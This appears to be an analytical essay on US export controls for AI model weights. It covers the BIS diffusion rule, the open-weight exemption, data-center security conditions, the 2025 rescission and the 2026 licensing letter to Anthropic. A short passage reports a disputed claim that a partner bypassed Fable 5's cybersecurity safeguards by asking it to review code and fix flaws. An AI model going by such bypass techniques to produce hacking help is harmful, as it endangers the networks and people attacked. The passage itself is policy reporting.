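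BIS was more comfortable with the exemption because it thought open models were less powerful, and it knew of none trained with as many as 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025 the exemption therefore exempted no existing model that the compute threshold would otherwise have covered. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put the threshold at roughly double the compute used to train even the most advanced closed models then available.

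That comparison has since changed, though perhaps less than the success of particular open models suggests. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were about 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Its later estimate for cyber capabilities, 6 to 7 months, is near the bottom of that range. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or passed their global counterparts in capability and adoption.

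The risk also depends on how capable open models are, not only on how far they trail closed ones. Even if the gap had stayed the same, open models in 2026 would be much more capable than the best closed models of January 2025, and BIS had expected the generation after those to make dangerous activities significantly easier. A constant gap limits how much an adversary gains relative to the United States, but not how much a downloaded model could help a terrorist. The benefits of open models have presumably grown too, as they have become useful for more work, so it is not obvious whether a new assessment would still favor the exemption.

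### The objection from inconsistency

Oddly, the exemption made it easier to publish weights to the whole world than to share them with one foreign company. An American developer that wanted to give a controlled model's weights to one bank in India would have needed a license, even if the bank kept them on a secure server and promised not to share them, and BIS would have presumed it should refuse. If the developer had instead put the same weights on a public website, anyone, including the bank and the Chinese military, could have downloaded them without a license.

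For China and other arms-embargoed countries, a summary table in Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) lists a presumption of denial for closed weights and names open-weight models as the only exclusion. An American company could also publish its weights without meeting the license exception's security conditions. If it instead used the exception to keep the same weights closed at its own data center in Warsaw, it had to store them on dedicated devices, limit how fast data could leave through each interface, and have no windows in the server area.

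If the aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries, publishing weights seems riskier than transferring them privately, yet BIS exempted publication and controlled private transfers. The original developers of an open model cannot control who gets it or how others use or alter it, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out. A developer that sends closed weights to one bank at least knows who has the file and can sue if the bank breaks its promise.

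One reply is that a published model helps everyone who wants to study it, adapt it or compete with its developer, whereas the bank's private copy helps the bank. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights create competition among cloud services, chips and applications as well as among models, and keep customers from being locked into one provider. The argument may be sound, but Microsoft has an interest in it because it sells cloud services on which customers run such models.

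This reply explains why a government might accept more risk from publication than from a private transfer, but not why the exemption had no upper limit. BIS weighed the benefits and risks of the open models it knew about, all below the threshold, and exempted every future one, however capable. It could have required a license above some higher level of capability, or a government test before publication. It presumably expected to revise the rule if more capable open models appeared, but a revision would have come too late for a model already on the internet.

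If a company secretly sends its weights to a foreign army, that army gains an advantage that the American government may not know about. When a company publishes its weights, everyone can test the model, including people who defend computer networks, and the government at least knows what its adversaries have. This is a good reason to worry about secret transfers, but the argument is weaker for biological weapons, because laboratories can't fix people's vulnerability to disease the way software companies patch programs.

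Another reply is that American free-speech law makes it difficult for the government to require permission before someone publishes, while a confidential delivery to a business partner is easier to regulate. Researchers and software companies also relied on BIS's long-standing exclusion for published material. These are good reasons to be cautious about requiring a license to publish, but they are unrelated to how dangerous a published model would be. BIS's exceptions to the exclusion for encryption software and gun files also show that it is willing to narrow it.

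Finally, BIS could expect most developers of the strongest models to protect them without being told to. A company that sells access to a model would lose much of its income if it gave the model away. It cannot fully prevent theft from a poorly guarded data center abroad, but a licensing rule with security conditions addresses that problem. The evidence in mid-2025 fit this expectation well, since the two models that Epoch AI placed above the threshold were both closed. But secrecy benefits the leading company most. A company that is behind may publish a model to win users, push down the leader's prices or sell other products, and that model could be as strong as the leader's was six months earlier. Developers' self-interest is therefore more reliable for delaying the publication of dangerous capabilities than for preventing it.

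### Whether the exemption encouraged publication

A developer could have avoided the licensing requirement by publishing its weights. The strength of that incentive depends on how much the control burdened a company that kept its weights closed.

The control placed little burden on the leading American developers, who could still serve customers through an API and use their own data centers in most countries. Publishing their weights would have spared them some security work but given their main product to their competitors.

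Companies that sell copies of their models for customers to run on their own machines had more reason to consider publishing the weights. A developer with many customers in India or Brazil would have needed a license for each, and would probably have been refused. It could instead have published the weights and charged for installation and support. Publishing an older model might also have raised the moving floor enough to free some of the developer's closed models, provided that they took less computation to train than the published one.

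The exemption probably mattered most to developers who already wanted to share their weights with some outsiders. Sending the weights to fifty vetted laboratories around the world could have required many export license applications, while a public release required none. Publishing the weights under terms that restricted redistribution also carried a legal risk that unrestricted publication avoided. The rule would have pushed a cautious developer toward either not sharing the weights abroad or releasing them to everyone.

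WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) reported that BIS gave up enforcing the rule two days before exporters had to start complying, so no one knows how developers would have responded to it. xAI did not promise to publish Grok 3 until three months later, so avoiding 4E091 is unlikely to have been its motive.

The same question arose in August 2026, when the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects that companies should have to reduce a model's foreseeable risks whether or not they release its weights. Such a requirement would remove the incentive to publish weights to escape review, because the duty would begin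 before the developer chose how to release the model. The government could still treat open and closed models differently. For an open model, reviewers would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and they would have only one chance to find a problem.

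## Who needed a license, and how far the rule reached

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license for every destination, even Canada and the United Kingdom, but its license exception covered most transfers that a large American developer was likely to make. Whether a company could receive weights under the exception depended mainly on where it was headquartered, and less on where it wanted to store them.

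BIS applied the license requirement worldwide instead of only to the countries that worried it. It had tried the narrower approach with chips, and Chinese companies had bought them through subsidiaries in countries the rules did not cover. BIS thought diversion would be even more dangerous with weights, because a terrorist group that obtained one copy might have the model's full abilities permanently. It also saw some risk of theft even when the recipient was a reliable company in an allied country, and the worldwide requirement let it set security conditions for those transfers too.

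### The 18 partners

The partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose them because their governments had acted to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and because each had an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further interests shared with the United States. The second criterion is so vague that a government left off the list could hardly have known what to change.

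The list included ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out the other 17, among them Poland, Austria and Portugal. Gibson Dunn pointed out that Israel, Singapore and some NATO members were also missing. In its view, Washington did not think any of these countries had adopted the controls on AI chips and computing power that the partners had.

A company had partner status if it and any ultimate parent had their headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners. For all other recipients, BIS would presume that it should refuse a license, according to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). An applicant could try to overcome this presumption by showing that it had adequate security and was unlikely to pass the weights on, but BIS did not say how much evidence would be enough.

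BIS explained this policy inconsistently. In one passage it applied the presumption of denial to "every license application" for weights, and a page later it promised a presumption of approval for partner destinations. Neither matches the regulation, which bases the presumption on where the recipient is headquartered. The difference would have mattered to the Tokyo branch of an Indian bank, which is in a partner country but is headquartered outside the listed countries. BIS would probably have refused it a license, because the regulation is binding.

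| Recipient's headquarters | Destination of the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States or a partner | Any country except those under a US arms embargo and Macau | No application needed, if the facility meets the security conditions |
| United States or a partner | A country under a US arms embargo, or Macau | License needed, probably refused |
| Anywhere else | Any country | License needed, with a presumption of denial |

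### Copies in Japan and Poland

Suppose the Californian developer from the earlier example wants to put a copy of its weights in its own data center near Tokyo to serve Japanese customers. BIS anticipated this kind of transfer, and said that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

The developer can use *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* (eCFR) if the recipient is an American or partner company, is outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and stores the weights in a facility that follows three sets of security guidelines. A Japanese subsidiary of the developer qualifies because its ultimate parent is American.

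The rule was slightly unclear about whether the security guidelines applied in Japan. The exception made all controlled weights subject to "additional requirements" that included the guidelines. But a separate part of the rule, on data centers that BIS had approved in advance, applied the guidelines only to weights stored outside the partner countries, which included Japan. A cautious developer would have followed the guidelines in Japan too.

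The guidelines clearly apply to a copy in the developer's own data center in Warsaw, and the exception covers that copy because the recipient is still an American company. A Polish company with an identical data center next door would need a license, which BIS would presumptively deny. Because the exception depends on the company's nationality rather than the data center's location, a Japanese company's Warsaw office could hold the weights without a license, but a Polish company's Tokyo office could not.

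The answer is less certain if the developer rents servers in Warsaw from a Polish cloud company. The exception depends on who the "entities obtaining the items" are, and a cloud company that can read the decrypted file has arguably obtained it.

The developer would have had to keep records, but not to tell BIS about either transfer. A company that received a large number of chips under the same exception had to sign a certification, which the exporter sent to BIS, but BIS required nothing similar for weights. The government added a code for the exception to its export filing system, and *New License Code C73 (AIA)* lists 4E091 among the items that exporters could file under it. Exporters generally don't file for purely electronic transfers, however, so the code would mostly have recorded shipments of drives, and BIS would have known much less about where weights were than about where advanced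 chips were.

### The security conditions

The first set of guidelines started with the standards the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that the data center met them, according to the text in AGORA. The operator needed ways to detect tampering and a plan for preventing the seizure of its chips. It also needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

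The second set concerned cybersecurity. Its least familiar requirement limited how fast data could leave through any interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. The operator had to cap each interface's output at the rate needed for its legitimate purpose. If someone could still extract the weights through the interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow, well-defined API.

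To get the two-terabyte file of a model with a trillion weights out in six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, a thief would need a steady 127 kilobytes a second. A chatbot sends out roughly that much text when it is answering several hundred people at once, so almost any commercial service would have needed the narrow API. The cap would still have helped a great deal, since an unrestricted gigabit connection could carry the same file away in under five hours.

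The third set of rules covered staff. The operator could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country or Macau. People who had worked for companies from those places needed extra vetting. For a developer with many Chinese-born engineers, this could have been harder to meet than the rules about guards and windows.

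BIS set a deadline of 15 January 2026 for meeting all three sets of requirements, eight months later than for the rest of the rule. Presumably a developer could have moved weights to Warsaw in the meantime without meeting them.

The conditions did not apply to weights stored in the United States. A developer could have kept one copy in a heavily guarded building in Warsaw and another on a much less secure server in California, and a thief would go after the second. BIS was using export controls, which are poorly suited to regulating how a company stores its own files domestically. The conditions could have kept foreign copies from becoming the easiest target, but could not have made the model secure overall.

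### Training on rented computers

Suppose a company from Mumbai rents computers in Virginia, trains a closed model there with more than 10²⁶ operations, and wants to take the weights home. Downloading them to Mumbai is an export because they were created in the United States, even though the company never imported a chip and developed the model itself. The company cannot use the exception because its headquarters are in India, so it needs a license, and BIS would review its application with a presumption of denial. A French company in the same position could take its weights to Paris under the exception.

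BIS addressed the cloud provider through a "red flag", a warning sign in its guidance that should make an exporter ask questions. A provider that helped a customer from outside the partner list train a model covered by 4E091 was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for any license required or tell the customer to do so before the export. BIS warned that if the customer then exported the weights without a license, there was a substantial risk that the provider had aided and abetted a violation.

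A provider would have had little trouble noticing such a customer. An H100, a leading Nvidia chip when BIS wrote the rule, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A customer could make the run less obvious by splitting it among several providers, but training would then be slower and harder.

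The red flag did not forbid the training, but BIS was stricter with chips exported from the United States. A company in Tokyo that received advanced chips under the exception had to promise not to rent them to companies from outside the partner list for training such models, unless BIS gave permission. The Mumbai company therefore could not have rented those chips in Japan for its training without that permission.

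Even in Virginia, a company from outside the list might have had few providers to choose from. BIS offered data-center operators a "validated end user" status, which let them receive large numbers of chips abroad without separate licenses. The largest American cloud companies had good reason to want this status. In return, the operator's whole corporate group had to agree not to train a controlled model anywhere in the world for a company from outside the list without BIS's permission. Fine-tuning an existing controlled model was allowed if it used no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original.

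The Mumbai company could also have needed a license before it moved the file. The waiver for deemed exports covered only "permanent regular employees" of American and partner companies. An Indian engineer could work with the weights at an American laboratory in Virginia without a license, but the Mumbai company would have needed one to let the same engineer inspect its own model there. Even at an American laboratory, the waiver might not have covered a visiting researcher or a short-term contractor. The waiver also removed only the regional-stability requirement. The entry's anti-terrorism control still applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea, so a laboratory might still have needed a license for engineers from those countries.

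### Models trained abroad

BIS used a foreign direct product rule to keep companies from avoiding the control by training their models outside the United States. Such a rule extends American export controls to items made abroad with specified American technology or equipment.

Foreign direct product rules were originally about factories. An item comes under American jurisdiction if the "plant" that made it, or a "major component" of the plant, depends on American technology in a specified way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this language to AI by treating the advanced chips and servers in a data center as major components of a plant and the weights as its product. If the EAR covered the chips, the regulations would also cover the weights of any model trained on them that exceeded the threshold. Most of the chips were made abroad, but BIS had already claimed jurisdiction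 over them under an earlier foreign direct product rule. A chip designed with American software and made in Taiwan could therefore come under US control, and so could a model trained on it in France.

If a Paris company trained a closed model in France on such chips, using French engineers and data, the EAR would cover the weights. The company would need no license to keep the weights in France and run them there. Under the exception, it could also copy them to its own data center in Warsaw if it followed the security guidelines. To give a copy to a Polish customer, however, it would need a license from BIS, which would apply a presumption of denial even though both companies were in the European Union.

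BIS specified that the rule still applied to the model after fine-tuning or quantization (storing each weight less precisely to save space), even if the company did this work on hardware that the EAR did not cover.

BIS also referred exporters of foreign-made weights to the wrong review policy. It cited the policy for chips, under which it would approve exports up to a quota of computing power for each country, but weights have no computing power to count against a quota. BIS's explanation makes clear that it meant to apply the same policy as for other controlled weights.

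Gibson Dunn called the scope of this rule "breathtaking" and expected few closed models to escape it, although the compute threshold would have excluded nearly all the models of the time. It also doubted that foreign developers would learn of the American claim of jurisdiction, or accept it if they did. A French company that hopes to buy more American chips has a strong reason to comply, but the doubt seems better founded for a Chinese company that already cannot buy the best ones and so has much less to lose.

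### Why a query was not an export

When someone in Warsaw queries a model in Virginia, only the question and the answer cross the Atlantic. Because 4E091 controlled the parameters themselves, neither the developer nor the user exported anything covered by that entry, however many queries the user made. If an answer contained controlled missile technology, for example, other entries on the control list might apply to it, as they would if an engineer had written it.

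The same reasoning covers a customer that pays for a private copy of the model on the developer's servers, or that fine-tunes the model through an API without receiving the new weights. But if the developer installs the model on the customer's own machines abroad, it exports the weights, even if the customer only queries the model. Sealing the model inside a locked server would not obviously change this, because the server has to decrypt the weights to run them.

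The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted people across the world to benefit from the most advanced models while the weights spread slowly. It argued that the delay would give researchers time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards. Its terms for validated data centers let them offer API access and rent out computers for running models, and BIS said it would restrict these services only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

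The distinction makes sense for preventing theft and the removal of safeguards, but it does less to limit what a hostile user can do with the model as it stands. A foreign intelligence service that wants help writing malicious code may be content with an account, if the developer doesn't notice who is using it. BIS left that problem to the developer. A foreign hospital or ministry, on the other hand, may find access through a service a poor substitute for the weights, because it has to send its data to someone else's computer and the developer can close its account.

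### Objections to the design

Most public objections in January 2025 were about chips. Far more companies wanted to buy chips than to receive another company's weights. On the day BIS announced the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the limits on chip exports to some EU members. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

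Their complaint applies to weights as well, as the Paris company's Polish customer shows. BIS would answer that partners had to have measures against diversion. But all 27 EU members apply the same EU regulation to dual-use exports, so they differ mostly in enforcement and in the national rules they add. BIS did not explain whether Poland lacked the enforcement or the additional rules.

The American chip industry objected to how BIS had made the rule. Nvidia complained that the administration had drafted it in secret. The Semiconductor Industry Association said the administration had rushed it out days before a new president took office, without meaningful input from industry. BIS had invited comments and given companies four months to prepare. However, comments were due by 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying, so BIS could hardly have considered the later ones by then.

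The headquarters test is the hardest part of the weights control to defend. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself wrote that the world could not get the full benefit of advanced AI unless "validated entities outside the United States" could obtain large numbers of chips or the models themselves. Yet it gave a Polish or Indian data center a way to become validated for chips but not for weights. Outside the partner countries, even a validated data center could hold controlled weights only if a company from the United States or a partner country owned or operated it.

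One defense of the difference is that a stolen copy of the weights does more harm than a few stolen chips. That is a strong reason to demand good security, but BIS had already written security conditions that it considered good enough for an American company in Warsaw. To refuse a Polish company that met the same conditions, it needed some reason to trust the Polish company less. Perhaps it thought it could more easily investigate and punish a company based in the United States or a partner country.

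The government had an aim besides preventing theft. In the BIS press release, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. A government outside the list could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to preserve its lead over friendly countries as well as hostile ones. Gibson Dunn thought President Trump's administration would share enough of these aims to keep much of the framework, and advised companies to prepare for it.

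## The May 2025 rescission and the 2026 orders on individual models

The Trump administration halted the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to a second tier. Jeffery Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to formalize the rescission by regulation and later issue a replacement rule, but gave no date for either.

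These complaints were mostly about chips. BIS's announcement did not mention weights, although the rule would have imposed the first export controls on them, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) pointed out. It is unclear whether the administration objected to controlling weights or dropped 4E091 only because it was in the same rule as the chip controls. Its actions in June 2026 suggest that it did not object in principle to controlling models.

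### The status of 4E091

BIS created 4E091 by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, so it has to publish another rule, not just a press release, to remove it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted after the May 2025 announcement that BIS had published no such rule and that the text of the EAR had not changed. In mid-August 2026, the electronic Code of Federal Regulations still contained the license exception and the paragraph on foreign-made weights.

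No replacement for the weights control seems to have appeared by the summer of 2026 either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), published on 30 June, still refers to a "non-enforcement policy" toward the old rule and discusses a new list entry for AI models only as something BIS could create.

The entry is better described as dormant than as repealed. A company that sends weights above the threshold to a customer in India without a license arguably still breaks the regulations, and is relying on BIS not to act. Some commentators write as if the entry had already been removed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, but the rescission was announced about four months later, and the announcement did not repeal the rule.

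BIS could withdraw that assurance with another instruction to its staff. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a later administration could in theory pursue an export made in 2026. The company would have a strong defense, since it relied on a public statement by the responsible official. But Kessler was instructing BIS staff, and the Justice Department prosecutes export crimes, so a careful exporter would at least keep records.

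### Controls on uses and users

BIS issued three pieces of guidance with the announcement. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists a policy statement on chips and other goods used to train AI models, advice on preventing the diversion of chips, and a warning about advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series.

The policy statement dealt with models most directly. BIS warned that an exporter may need a license to supply chips if it knows that someone will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered cloud companies abroad that already had the chips, and Americans who help with such training. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for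 Companies* (2025) concluded that companies now had to do more of their own checks but were freer to work with countries that the old rule would have limited.

BIS could do this without a new list entry, because Part 744 of the EAR contains separate controls that depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with an item. These controls can apply to anything the EAR cover, including items not on the control list.

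Suppose a distributor in Texas sells ordinary servers, which no list entry covers, to a data center in Malaysia. The distributor needs a license if it knows that the data center will use them to train a model for a Chinese military intelligence agency. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so the distributor cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring the signs.

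The same controls apply to weights, so the rescission didn't leave them entirely uncontrolled. Unpublished weights in the United States are subject to the EAR whether or not anyone enforces 4E091. A developer that knows its customer in Dubai is buying for a Chinese intelligence agency therefore needs a license to send the weights, whether the model was trained with 10²³ operations or 10²⁶.

An end-use control depends on what the exporter knows, which is a weakness because an intelligence agency can hide its purpose by buying through a front company. BIS can get around this by sending the exporter an "is informed" letter, which states that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk and needs a license. A company that has received the letter can no longer claim ignorance.

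Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has sent these letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. The letters are private, normally concern specific customers, and often come before a public rule. In August 2022, for instance, Nvidia received a letter about sales of its best AI chips to China, and BIS published a general rule on such chips six weeks later.

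### The letter to Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it gave only to selected partners because of its strong hacking abilities. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes as a public version with cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

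Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting, reexporting or transferring Mythos or Fable to any country or foreign person. Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. He threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for violations.

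Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users, including Americans, whom the government had not ordered it to stop serving. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

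Reviving 4E091 would not have achieved this. The entry covered the weights themselves, so foreign users could have kept querying Fable through an API. BIS had also waived most of the deemed-export requirement for the permanent employees of American companies. Lutnick's letter, while it was in force, covered both foreign users and foreign staff, so it went considerably further than the Biden administration's rule.

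### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. The EAR lets BIS require a license by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user or use. The 2018 Act authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters quoted an export control expert as saying that the department had never used the second power before.

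Neither power fits the letter well. The military-intelligence provision covers a short list of countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick also required a license for users in Canada and Japan. The statutory power has no such list, but the Act requires an interagency and public notice process. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department had followed that process. Lutnick appears to have combined the speed of a military-intelligence letter with the wider reach of the power over emerging technologies.

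The bigger legal problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's output, and any access to the running model.

Controlling the weights is the easiest option to defend, because weights are an item that someone can send abroad. But users never receive the weights, so a control on them alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

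A control on the content of a model's answers would rest on the definition of technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable wrote a working tool for breaking into computers, that answer might need a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick named the models, not particular answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help build. This theory also covers only dangerous answers. To justify cutting off a foreign user who wants help with a spreadsheet, the government has to argue that Anthropic's filters are too weak to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones.

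The third possibility, a control on access, comes closest to what Lutnick seems to have meant, but it conflicts with BIS's past position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS took the view that using software on a remote computer is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS also said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology does not release it.

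Commerce could reply that a model is different because distillation lets a user copy some of its ability without access to the weights. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse engineering. People can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison works less well for users abroad, because sending them object code is an ordinary export. Even so, an answer from Fable is not a copy of Fable in any form, and a ban on a user's first question is hard to justify by the risk of distillation, which becomes a serious concern only after a very large number of answers.

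Mayer Brown also sees evidence against the government in the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, and it would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The history of the ENFORCE Act weakens this argument, because BIS controlled weights in 2025 without that bill, even though its sponsor had thought it necessary. The advisory opinions are better evidence because in them BIS interpreted its own rules.

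The Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion for published software gave Anthropic a "plausible out". That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had opened a service to the public but nobody could download Fable or pass it on.

### The dispute over the danger

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whom Rozenshtein quotes. In that account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could bypass Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and called the export control a last resort.

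Anthropic gave a different account, saying the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. According to the company, testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before release without finding a method that broadly unlocked its hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

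Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to such techniques, so recalling models over narrow techniques would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a good argument against the letter, but it isn't conclusive because it covers only the vulnerabilities in one demonstration. If Fable was the more capable model, using the same bypass on other code might have revealed flaws that GPT-5.5 would miss. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government has not released its evidence. Mayer Brown criticized the letter's reach but thought that public information about the models' offensive abilities gave the finding of a military-intelligence risk some factual basis.

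Anthropic's conflict with the government made the government's account harder to trust. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. These facts are consistent with retaliation, but also with a sincere fear of a new model that its developer had declined to withdraw.

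### How the models came back

Lutnick relaxed the requirement two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter of 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the recipients as American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

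He left the restrictions on Fable in place, so the model that Anthropic had held back from the public because of its hacking abilities returned before Fable, which had added safeguards. This makes sense if the concern was who would use the models, since the government could check a list of organizations but not everyone with a Fable account.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models after eighteen days. Access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

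No published regulation imposes those duties on AI developers. The department obtained them by negotiating with one company while that company's best products were offline. The commitments are modest, and most people would probably want any developer to make them, but the one about future models gives the government a say that lasts much longer than the original problem.

### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

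Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score highly enough to be "covered frontier models". The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose with the government.

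The President included a clause saying that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The letter to Anthropic does not formally contradict this clause, although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it a stark contradiction. The clause only prevents officials from using that section as a basis for licensing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Lutnick relied on export control law, so he did not need any authority from the order. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer would surely have noticed what happened to Anthropic.

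OpenAI made that decision within two weeks. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for the limited release. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July.

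OpenAI seems to have received no letter or license requirement. The government got the delay by asking for it, so there was no order to challenge and no legal definition of what OpenAI had to do to end it. In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which organizations got early access, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

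Officials completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cited people familiar with the framework, who said it asks developers to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for testing. This likely covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta. The same people thought developers and the White House might disagree about what counts as state of the art. Industry executives said skipping the voluntary test would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterward. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

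### A list entry compared with a letter

The two administrations used the same body of law differently. BIS published 4E091 with a numerical threshold and gave companies four months to prepare. Anthropic had a few hours to prepare, and its customers learned of the letter when the models stopped working. Other developers could not read Lutnick's letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. It named two products but included no test that developers could use to determine whether other models would be covered.

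This uncertainty affects more than the company that gets the letter. Developers could usually tell in advance whether 4E091 would cover a model. After June 2026, they also had to guess how officials would react to a bypass that someone might discover after release. The four House members asked whether the department had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. Foreign customers, such as a hospital choosing an American model, would have wanted to know the same things.

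One argument for the letter is that a compute threshold could not have dealt with this problem. Training a model takes the same number of operations whether its safeguards work or fail, and 4E091 did not concern safeguards on a service. If a government learns that people can use a public model to attack hospitals' computers, it needs a way to act within a day or two, and it may need to restrict that model without restricting every other model of the same size. The government can also lift a letter as soon as the developer fixes the flaw. The Center for American Progress, one of the harsher critics, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

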